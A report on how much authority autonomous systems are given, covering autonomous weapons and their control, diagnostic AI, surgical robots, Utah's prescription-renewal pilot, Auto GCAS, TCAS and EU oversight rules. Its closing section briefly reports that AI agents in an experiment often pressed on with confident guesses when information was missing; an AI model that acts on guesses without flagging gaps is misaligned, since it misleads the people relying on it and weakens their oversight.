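Certification has a clear advantage over an approval button because it requires evidence that the weapon works. But the comparison with people requires a human error rate, which is difficult to measure in combat. The tests also have to resemble the conditions of use, as they do for the rescue drone, but an enemy will deliberately create conditions that the tests didn't cover. A certificate should therefore list the targets, terrain and countermeasures tested, and lapse when these change. Even then, it would show how often the weapon is right on average, and a commander would still have to decide whether to use it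 on a particular day.

The purpose of control affects how strict it should be. Crootof, a legal scholar, warns that requiring full knowledge of the target area and a way to abort every attack would ban many precision-guided weapons and ship guns. Forces might then use less accurate weapons and kill more civilians. Crootof would instead treat existing law, including distinction, proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions, as a minimum. This avoids that harm, but leaves commanders without guidance on how much more control to keep.

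### Is control before launch enough?

Eggert, who contributed to the same book as Schraagen, objects that control before activation doesn't remove the need for control afterwards. In one of Eggert's examples, people program a weapon to attack enemy combatants. The weapon later selects the individuals, and it may be unclear why one person was attacked and not another.

Schraagen first replies that people can supervise most existing weapons after activation. The exceptions in 2024 were the Harpy and possibly the Saker Scout, a drone used in Ukraine that can reportedly identify 64 types of military object. This fairly described the weapons then in use, but the objection still applies to the exceptions, and jamming gives armies a reason to build more weapons that people can't supervise after activation.

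Schraagen's second reply is that nobody should want control over the Harpy after launch unless they distrust its target criteria or its tests. This overlooks how the target's surroundings can change after launch. Tests can show that the Harpy reliably recognises radars, but not whether a bus full of evacuees has since stopped beside one. For the same reason, Schraagen is too quick to say that the Harpy would comply with proportionality. Whether an attack complies depends on what the commander could reasonably expect to be near the radar, so it depends on the area and the hour as well as the weapon.

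Schraagen also expects testers to catch any weapon that strays outside its limits. But in Eggert's example, the weapon works as instructed and attacks a combatant. The worry is that nobody chose that person or judged the circumstances of that attack.

Eggert also argues that people can be responsible for a weapon's wrongful harm only if they could have prevented it. They would then always need to be able to intervene, which might leave no room for autonomy. Schraagen replies that we can't reasonably expect intervention when a ship has seconds to defend itself, and that ship guns pose little risk to people because they fire at objects. The first point is convincing, but the second isn't, because the object that the Patriot's crew thought they were firing at had two people in it.

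More broadly, Schraagen answers that autonomy and control can coexist, because people set the mission's limits and the weapon acts freely only within them. This removes the logical contradiction but doesn't establish that the limits are good enough. The two sides can be partly reconciled on this point, because control before launch is sufficient if the facts that people relied on are likely to remain true until the strike. A ship's gun acts within seconds in a space its crew can watch, so Schraagen's position is reasonable there. A building won't move during a missile's flight, although people may enter it. A munition that searches a populated area for hours could meet circumstances that nobody considered, so Eggert's objection fully applies. A commander could respond by shrinking the area, shortening the search or keeping a radio link.

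Eggert also argues that human control doesn't guarantee respect for human dignity. People can be extremely cruel, and a dictator could keep perfect control of a weapon that kills civilians. Schraagen answers that spreading control over many people makes it harder for one malevolent person to misuse it, and that democratic governments hold their forces to account. That gives no protection under a dictatorship. Even in a democracy, sharing control among hundreds of people can leave nobody responsible for correcting a known fault, as happened with the Patriot's identification equipment.

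### What pushes autonomy up and what holds it down

Speed is the most familiar reason to give weapons more autonomy. A missile that flies at 700 metres a second and comes into view five kilometres from a ship reaches it in about seven seconds, so a crew that needs ten seconds to understand the alarm and approve a shot would be too late. But this argument applies to defence. A force that attacks a building can usually wait, and if its staff can't keep up, its own software may be producing targets too quickly. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

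Jamming also gives attackers a reason to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that can find the target itself may still complete the attack after losing its link, when a remotely piloted one would be useless. But once contact is lost, people can no longer supervise the weapon or abort the attack, so the only limits on it are those they set before launch.

The number of weapons affects how much autonomy they need, because people to supervise them are scarce. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a new US headquarters that would unite the military's scattered drone programmes. The Pentagon wants it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission includes building affordable uncrewed systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment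 with cheap weapons. Assigning a pilot to every drone would make that much harder. The earlier estimate for rescue drones was at most nine per supervisor, on favourable assumptions, so a force that launches hundreds together must either employ many supervisors or let the drones do more alone.

Law, unpredictability and commanders' distrust favour tighter limits on autonomy. In Schraagen's example, a coalition commander must decide whether to use an AI system that an ally developed. Experts say they have tested it, but the tests may not match the battlefield, and there is no time to explain how the system works. The commander is accountable for the result and might well refuse to use it. Cummings would put the burden of proof on the manufacturer and the military branch that buys the weapon, which seems fairer because they have the time and the data.

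Distrust is probably the least dependable of these restraints. A commander who is losing a battle may accept a weapon they would reject in peacetime. Legal limits don't depend on how the battle is going, but enforcing them requires someone who can find out what the weapon did.

The surroundings also affect how much autonomy is sensible. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks telling these apart takes human judgement.

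Ramos's experience is less clear evidence for this than the article suggests. As a platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. The platoon hit the wrong location and two American soldiers were wounded. Human judgement failed under good conditions, and Ramos accepts that software which flagged contradictions might have helped, so the case supports giving people better information. It also shows one advantage of a human decision, since Ramos took responsibility at once and everyone knew who had given the order.

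### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine suggest that autonomous weapons have already killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) summarises two cases from news reports. The article argues for a treaty, so it is not a neutral account.

In the first case, about two years before the article, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets. He said that after a launch, "we know everything will be dead" inside the area the user has picked. A manufacturer has an interest in making its product sound effective, and the summary includes no independent check of how the drones chose their targets. If his description is accurate, the chosen area was the main limit on the attack. That might be acceptable in a field that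 holds only enemy soldiers, but a wounded or surrendering soldier, whom the law protects, would be in as much danger as the others.

In the second case, a Russian drone with experimental AI killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Forensic analysis found that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

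This evidence is stronger because investigators examined the drone, but the case less clearly involved an autonomous weapon in the American sense. If the operators chose that particular station, the drone was closer to a guided missile with poor navigation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that they selected a category of target, which would make it closer to a loitering munition. Either way, the deaths seem to have occurred because the drone failed to fly over a building, not because it selected people to attack. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, so the most serious wrong may have been the human choice of target.

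Both cases bear on Schraagen's 2024 comment, about warnings of drones that use AI to find and kill people, that "this technology may never materialize". That doubt was shaky even then, because the same chapter mentions a disputed report of an autonomous drone attack in Libya in 2020 and a report that Ukraine was using the Saker Scout in autonomous mode. If the account of Bakhmut is right, drones that find and kill soldiers within a chosen area now exist, and Schraagen was wrong about them. Neither case involves the swarms with face recognition shown in *Slaughterbots*, the film Schraagen was answering.

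The cases also weaken Schraagen's assumption that commanders will refuse weapons they can't predict, since at least one side used an experimental system near civilians. Schraagen's warning that weapons tested in good conditions may fail in war is better supported, because the drone in Zaporizhzhia couldn't get past a building.

It is hard to hold anyone accountable for such an attack. Some lawyers argue that existing law is adequate because whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that once jamming begins, nobody can verify what the drone saw, even after the attack, and that international criminal law requires intent. A commander whose drone kills unforeseeably while out of contact is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted. The article proposes duties for states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that make them.

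Forces could make investigations easier without waiting for new law. Before each launch, they could record the target profile, the area, the time limit, what they knew about civilians there and who approved the attack. An investigator could then judge whether the launch was reasonable, although the record wouldn't show what the drone's sensors detected.

### Limits set by the supplier

Companies that supply AI may also try to limit its military use. According to Nguyen and Horowitz, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the Pentagon from using its model in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused to drop the two limits, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. By June 2026, the two sides were in a legal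 dispute.

The White House memorandum of that month favoured government control of systems after delivery. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, although they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

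There is a strong case against a remote off switch, because a commander can't plan around a weapon that a company might disable during a battle, and no one elected the company. A limit written into a contract avoids the planning problem, since the commander knows about it beforehand and can choose another tool. The supplier may also know better than the customer where its model is unreliable. California relies on the same kind of knowledge when it has manufacturers propose the conditions in which their driverless cars may operate.

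"All lawful purposes" is also a very broad limit. The AI principles in Directive 3000.09 call for explicit, well-defined uses and testing within those uses. A broad contract can still leave the department to define each use separately, but then the restrictions that the supplier's limits would have provided must come from the department's own review, much of which the department can rewrite.

A supplier has the strongest case for setting limits when they concern what its model can't do safely. Whether the state should have autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance is a political question. Nguyen argues that Congress should set limits on these uses, and this seems right, because a law would bind every supplier and every administration until Congress changed it. Without a law, a company's refusal has limited effect if a competitor accepts the work. Horowitz is concerned that the United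 States could lose the talent and technology of a leading AI company through the government's approach.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules could limit autonomous weapons across many armed forces. Governments have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The treaty's 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

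The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The members will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted.

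Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 supporters (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though JURIST describes these states as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

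Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft's wording changed during the final night. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of the account rely on what delegates said in private. At about 2 am the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3.30 am the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".

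The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. The Swiss assessment is defensible only in the narrow sense that the experts now have a deadline and a text to produce. Any member can still stop that text from becoming binding.

The substance is unsettled too. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the experts' latest report covered human control before and during a weapon's use, but left a gap for weapons that nobody can observe after launch and assigned no responsibility to the companies that build them. The next text could address the first problem by requiring tighter limits on area, time and targets for any weapon that may lose contact. Løvold argues that states that want binding rules should now pursue them outside the convention.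 Doing so could let them agree on stricter terms, but a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind two of the powers most likely to use these weapons.

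## Setting the limits in medicine and aviation

Armed forces largely approve their own weapons and publish little about how well the weapons work. In medicine and civil aviation, an outside regulator usually decides what a machine may do, and more of the evidence is public. These differences make it easier to see why people let some machines act without approval and supervise others closely.

### An eye test without a specialist

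Diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina, causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. A system named IDx-DR lets ordinary clinics test for the disease. Staff photograph the patient's eyes, and within seconds the software decides whether the patient needs to see a specialist. In April 2018 IDx-DR became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the images.

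*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these without knowing the software's result. The maker, IDx, funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company away from it until the data were final.

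For 819 people, both the software and the readers produced a result.

| | Readers found more than mild disease | Readers found mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
| Software detected disease | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not detect it | 25 | 556 |

The software detected 87 per cent of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of those without it (its specificity). Both figures beat the targets agreed beforehand, 85 and 82.5 per cent respectively. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial firmly ruled out a sensitivity of 75 per cent or less.

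Most of the errors were fairly mild. The software detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and a false alarm led only to an unnecessary appointment. The 25 people it missed were worse off, because they might not be tested again for a year. An almost identical version had reached 97 per cent sensitivity in the laboratory, partly because the images were better. The difference is a good reason to test a machine with the people who will operate it.

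The software also rejects photographs that are too poor in quality to read. It rejected those of 33 people, ten of whom turned out to have the disease. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, a clinic must immediately retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

The FDA limited the system to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. The system doesn't screen for glaucoma, another cause of blindness, and a clinic may not use it as if it did. IDx also had to specify which software changes would be large enough to need a new FDA submission.

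Permission has not led to much use. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report that the first two autonomous systems account for less than 0.1 per cent of American screenings. They attribute this to slow photography and the frequent need for eye drops to widen the pupils. Most of them work for a competitor, so they have an interest in this explanation. The competitor's system reached 92 to 93 per cent sensitivity in three studies.

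### What surgical robots decide

Most surgical robots decide much less than IDx-DR does. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) graded the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 on a five-level scale.

| Level | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves only as the surgeon directs |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out specific subtasks under supervision |
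| 3. Conditional autonomy | Performs whole tasks while the surgeon oversees it and can intervene |
| 4. High autonomy | Performs complete procedures with minimal intervention |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement |

*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, puts 86 per cent of cleared robots at Level 1 and 6 per cent at Level 3. The best-known robot, da Vinci, is at Level 1 because a surgeon steers every movement from a console.

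By contrast, *Surgery 4.0*, published in August, places laser eye surgery at Level 4, along with robots that mill bone for implants and machines that aim radiation at a target in the brain. In each case a person approves a plan, and the machine then carries it out as a programmed sequence.

The disagreement is mostly about what the levels measure. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. An eye laser executes almost the whole procedure, but the surgeon sets the parameters and supervises. The laser is therefore closer to automation than to a machine teammate, and its high autonomy level is not evidence that robots can be trusted to choose where to cut.

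A company can usually obtain FDA clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which may not require a new clinical trial. This is reasonable for a slightly better version of a robot that surgeons steer. But a robot that made its own surgical decisions would need evidence about those decisions, which a comparison with a steered robot couldn't provide. Lee and colleagues argue that regulation has not kept pace with the growing autonomy of surgical robots.

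A surgical robot depends on the surgeon when it reaches its limits. A bone-milling robot follows a plan matched to the patient's anatomy, so if the leg shifts, the robot has to stop before it cuts in the wrong place. The surgeon can then realign the robot or finish by hand, if they still have the skill.

### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. The system may extend a prescription by 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). The system questions the patient, checks for reasons not to renew, and passes uncertain cases to a clinician.

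*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 permitted drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The news site techdatorom (2026) lists the exclusions as controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit disorder, painkillers and injections. Many of the excluded drugs are easy to abuse or hard to dose, so a wrong renewal could do more harm.

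The company and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set the limits in an agreement. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived the requirements and that the FDA signalled it would not intervene. IDx had to complete its trial before clinics could use its system, whereas Utah is collecting much of the evidence from actual patients. To protect these patients, physicians review the system's output for the first 250.

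The trial was still in its first phase when the state published the first five months of results in May, so headlines about an AI that prescribes without a doctor were premature. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations.

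Whether this is good enough depends on what the disagreements were about. It matters little if a physician would have chosen a shorter renewal, but much more if the physician spotted a dangerous interaction. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Agreement also doesn't show that patients had good outcomes, and it will be inflated if physicians see the AI's answer before they form their own.

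Even 250 reviews without a disagreement would be evidence only that the error rate is below about 1.2 per cent. If the 250 were spread evenly over 192 drugs, each drug would have little more than one patient. The state would learn much more by requiring 250 reviews for every class of drug before it let the AI renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

Another open question is what information the system needs. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the health record kept by the patient's regular provider. If a patient doesn't mention a recent kidney problem that makes a drug unsafe, a system without the record might miss it. The office compared the information the system would have with what clinicians usually know when they renew a prescription. That is a fair standard, but some clinicians have the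 record and know the patient.

The people who license Utah's clinicians say the programme blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the state's medical board wanted it halted. The board may be too cautious, since a patient who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need. But the state should have consulted the board before the launch, because its members know how renewals go wrong.

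### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16 fighter to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the jet's path and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

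The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system. Their main difficulty was that fighter pilots dive and fly low on purpose. A system that pulled up too soon would ruin attacks, and pilots would want to switch it off. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when required to prevent a collision with the ground. It therefore waits until almost the last moment at which its manoeuvre would still work. A pilot diving on purpose would normally have started to pull up by then, so the delay helps to distinguish a deliberate dive from an accidental one.

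A simplified calculation shows how late that is. If a jet dives at speed *v* and angle *γ*, takes a time *τ* to roll upright and then curves upwards with acceleration *a*, it loses a height of

*h* = *vτ* sin *γ* + *v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / *a*

In an invented example, the jet dives at 250 metres a second, takes one second to roll, and then pulls up with an acceleration of 39 metres a second squared. It loses about 340 metres of height in a 30-degree dive and about 1,020 in a 60-degree dive, so the system can't take over at one fixed height. If the system acted two seconds sooner in the shallower dive, it would take over at about 590 metres, where the pilot might still be aiming at a target. A real system also adds a margin for errors in the map and the jet's position.

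The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. Popular Science describes two saves over Nevada, about six months apart, in which the pilot had passed out. An unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance of recovering, so these saves are convincing even though nobody can repeat the flights without the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but this is a developer's estimate. A count of saves also leaves out needless activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent.

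The pilot can override the system, as Defence Blog notes. The system's decision is therefore final only when the pilot is unable to override it. A disoriented pilot might override it by mistake, but without an override nobody could correct a system that pulled up because of a faulty map.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a different safeguard, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. When a collision threatens, usually 15 to 35 seconds ahead, the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre.

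On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller responsible for them, in Zurich, was working alone at two stations and noticed the danger late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and they collided, killing all 71 people on board.

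The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller didn't know what instructions TCAS had given the crews, and TCAS couldn't take account of the controller's instructions. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so crews from different countries could differ on which instruction to follow.

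International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path. TCAS therefore has authority over the controller, even though it doesn't operate the aircraft's controls. It has this authority because it has fresher information about the two aircraft and can give both crews compatible instructions at once.

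The rescue service has a similar problem if its drone and a helicopter try to avoid each other. A rule that the drone always descends and the helicopter always climbs would be better than letting each choose, provided pilots and software both follow it and the drone has room to descend.

### Europe's levels for AI in aircraft

TCAS and Auto GCAS follow rules that engineers wrote. Software that learns from data is harder to check, because nobody can trace each decision to a written rule. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), groups AI into four levels by its relationship with the person using it. A more detailed EASA paper from 2024 subdivides the upper three.

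| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A and 1B | Adds to what the person perceives (1A) or helps them choose (1B) | Makes the decision and carries it out |
| 2A and 2B | Cooperates (2A) or collaborates (2B), and can act automatically | Oversees everything and can override it at any time |
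| 3A | Decides and acts | Monitors it remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Takes no part |

The important step is from Level 2, where the person remains accountable for the operation, to Level 3, where the AI has full authority. EASA acknowledges that it will have to reconsider who is accountable at Level 3.

These levels describe how much authority the AI has, so EASA also considers how much damage a failure could do. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would not initially accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components, even if the AI only assisted the crew. This is better than relying on levels alone, because bad advice to a pilot who has no time to check it can be as dangerous as a bad action the AI takes automatically.

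The older systems show that the levels can be awkward to apply. EASA doesn't apply them to rule-based software it has already certified, but if it did, TCAS would resemble Level 1 because pilots carry out its instructions, even though they have almost no freedom to refuse. Auto GCAS would resemble Level 2 when the pilot is alert and Level 3 when the pilot is unconscious.

None of this guidance is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first regulations for AI that assists people or works with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to comments on the proposal as of September 2026. Its draft guidance on Level 3, released in June, covers operations in which the person is elsewhere or absent.

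EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It expects the person to have a workable role, with training, alerts, an override and a way to recover, and it suggests that regulators ask whether this role is realistic when something goes wrong. Asking this would have exposed the problem at Überlingen, where the rules left a single controller to catch the conflict.

### What Article 14 requires

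The EU's AI Act applies the idea of human oversight across many fields. Article 14 requires the companies that provide high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
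- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though police and border authorities are sometimes exempt.

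These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July, moved the date for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Under the Act's original text, this group includes many medical devices. In aviation, the Act mostly works through EASA's own rules, and it doesn't cover military systems such as Auto GCAS.

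IDx-DR could probably satisfy Article 14, since a doctor can ignore its result and refer the patient anyway. Level 3 aviation is a harder case. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's draft, describes a proposal for "delegated oversight", in which a separate system emulates a watchful human. An independent monitor may well be safer than a bored person, but software alone doesn't seem to meet Article 14's requirement for oversight by natural persons.

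A more practical weakness is that people can have all these abilities and still fail to use them, like the test-track drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at. Companies can plant errors to find out how often this happens.

### When the machine can have the last word

| System | What it decides | Who can overrule it | Cost of acting wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Whether to refer a patient | The doctor | An unnecessary appointment, or a missed disease |
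| Eye laser | Very little, since it follows a plan | The surgeon | Permanent damage to the eye |
| Utah's renewal system | Whether to renew a drug | A physician, during the first phase | Up to 90 days on the wrong drug |
| Auto GCAS | When to pull up | The pilot, if conscious | A spoiled manoeuvre |
| TCAS | Whether to climb or descend | The pilot, only if obeying is dangerous | A change of height, or a new conflict |

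Auto GCAS and TCAS have so much authority because a person may not react in time. IDx-DR has its authority because many patients would otherwise have no test at all. Speed isn't the reason there, since a patient can wait a few days for a specialist to read a photograph.

Speed isn't enough to justify automatic action either. Fast automatic action is much easier to justify when a false alarm does little harm. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, and their system was fast, but launching a missile needlessly kills people. A fighter pilot loses only a few seconds if the aircraft pulls up when it didn't need to.

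All five systems have a narrow task, so their makers can test them by listing the conditions, defining an error and counting how often it happens. Where an error would be permanent, as with the eye laser, people make the decision and the machine only carries it out. Utah's system is the least settled case, because the right answer depends on a patient's whole history and the harm from a wrong answer may appear weeks later.

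General-purpose AI agents lack most of these conditions. Users can ask them for almost anything, so a trial of 900 cases could not cover their work. Developers often update them, whereas IDx had to lock its software for the trial and specify which later changes would need review. Some results are easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests, but nobody has a reference standard for whether a message will embarrass a colleague. These agents can delete files or send money, and they seldom face an emergency that would justify acting before a person can answer.

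They are also poor at recognising when they lack information. IDx-DR can reject a blurred photograph, but the agents in the experiment with missing information often carried on with a confident guess. Pilots now have a rule for whose instruction to follow when two conflict, but there is no settled rule of this kind for agents from different companies.

An organisation can still create these conditions for one permission at a time. It could let an agent change code in a copy of a program, run a fixed set of tests and discard the copy if they fail. The task would be narrow, the result measurable and the action reversible. Permission to release the program to customers would need separate evidence, because the tests may miss a fault that harms customers before anyone can undo the release.
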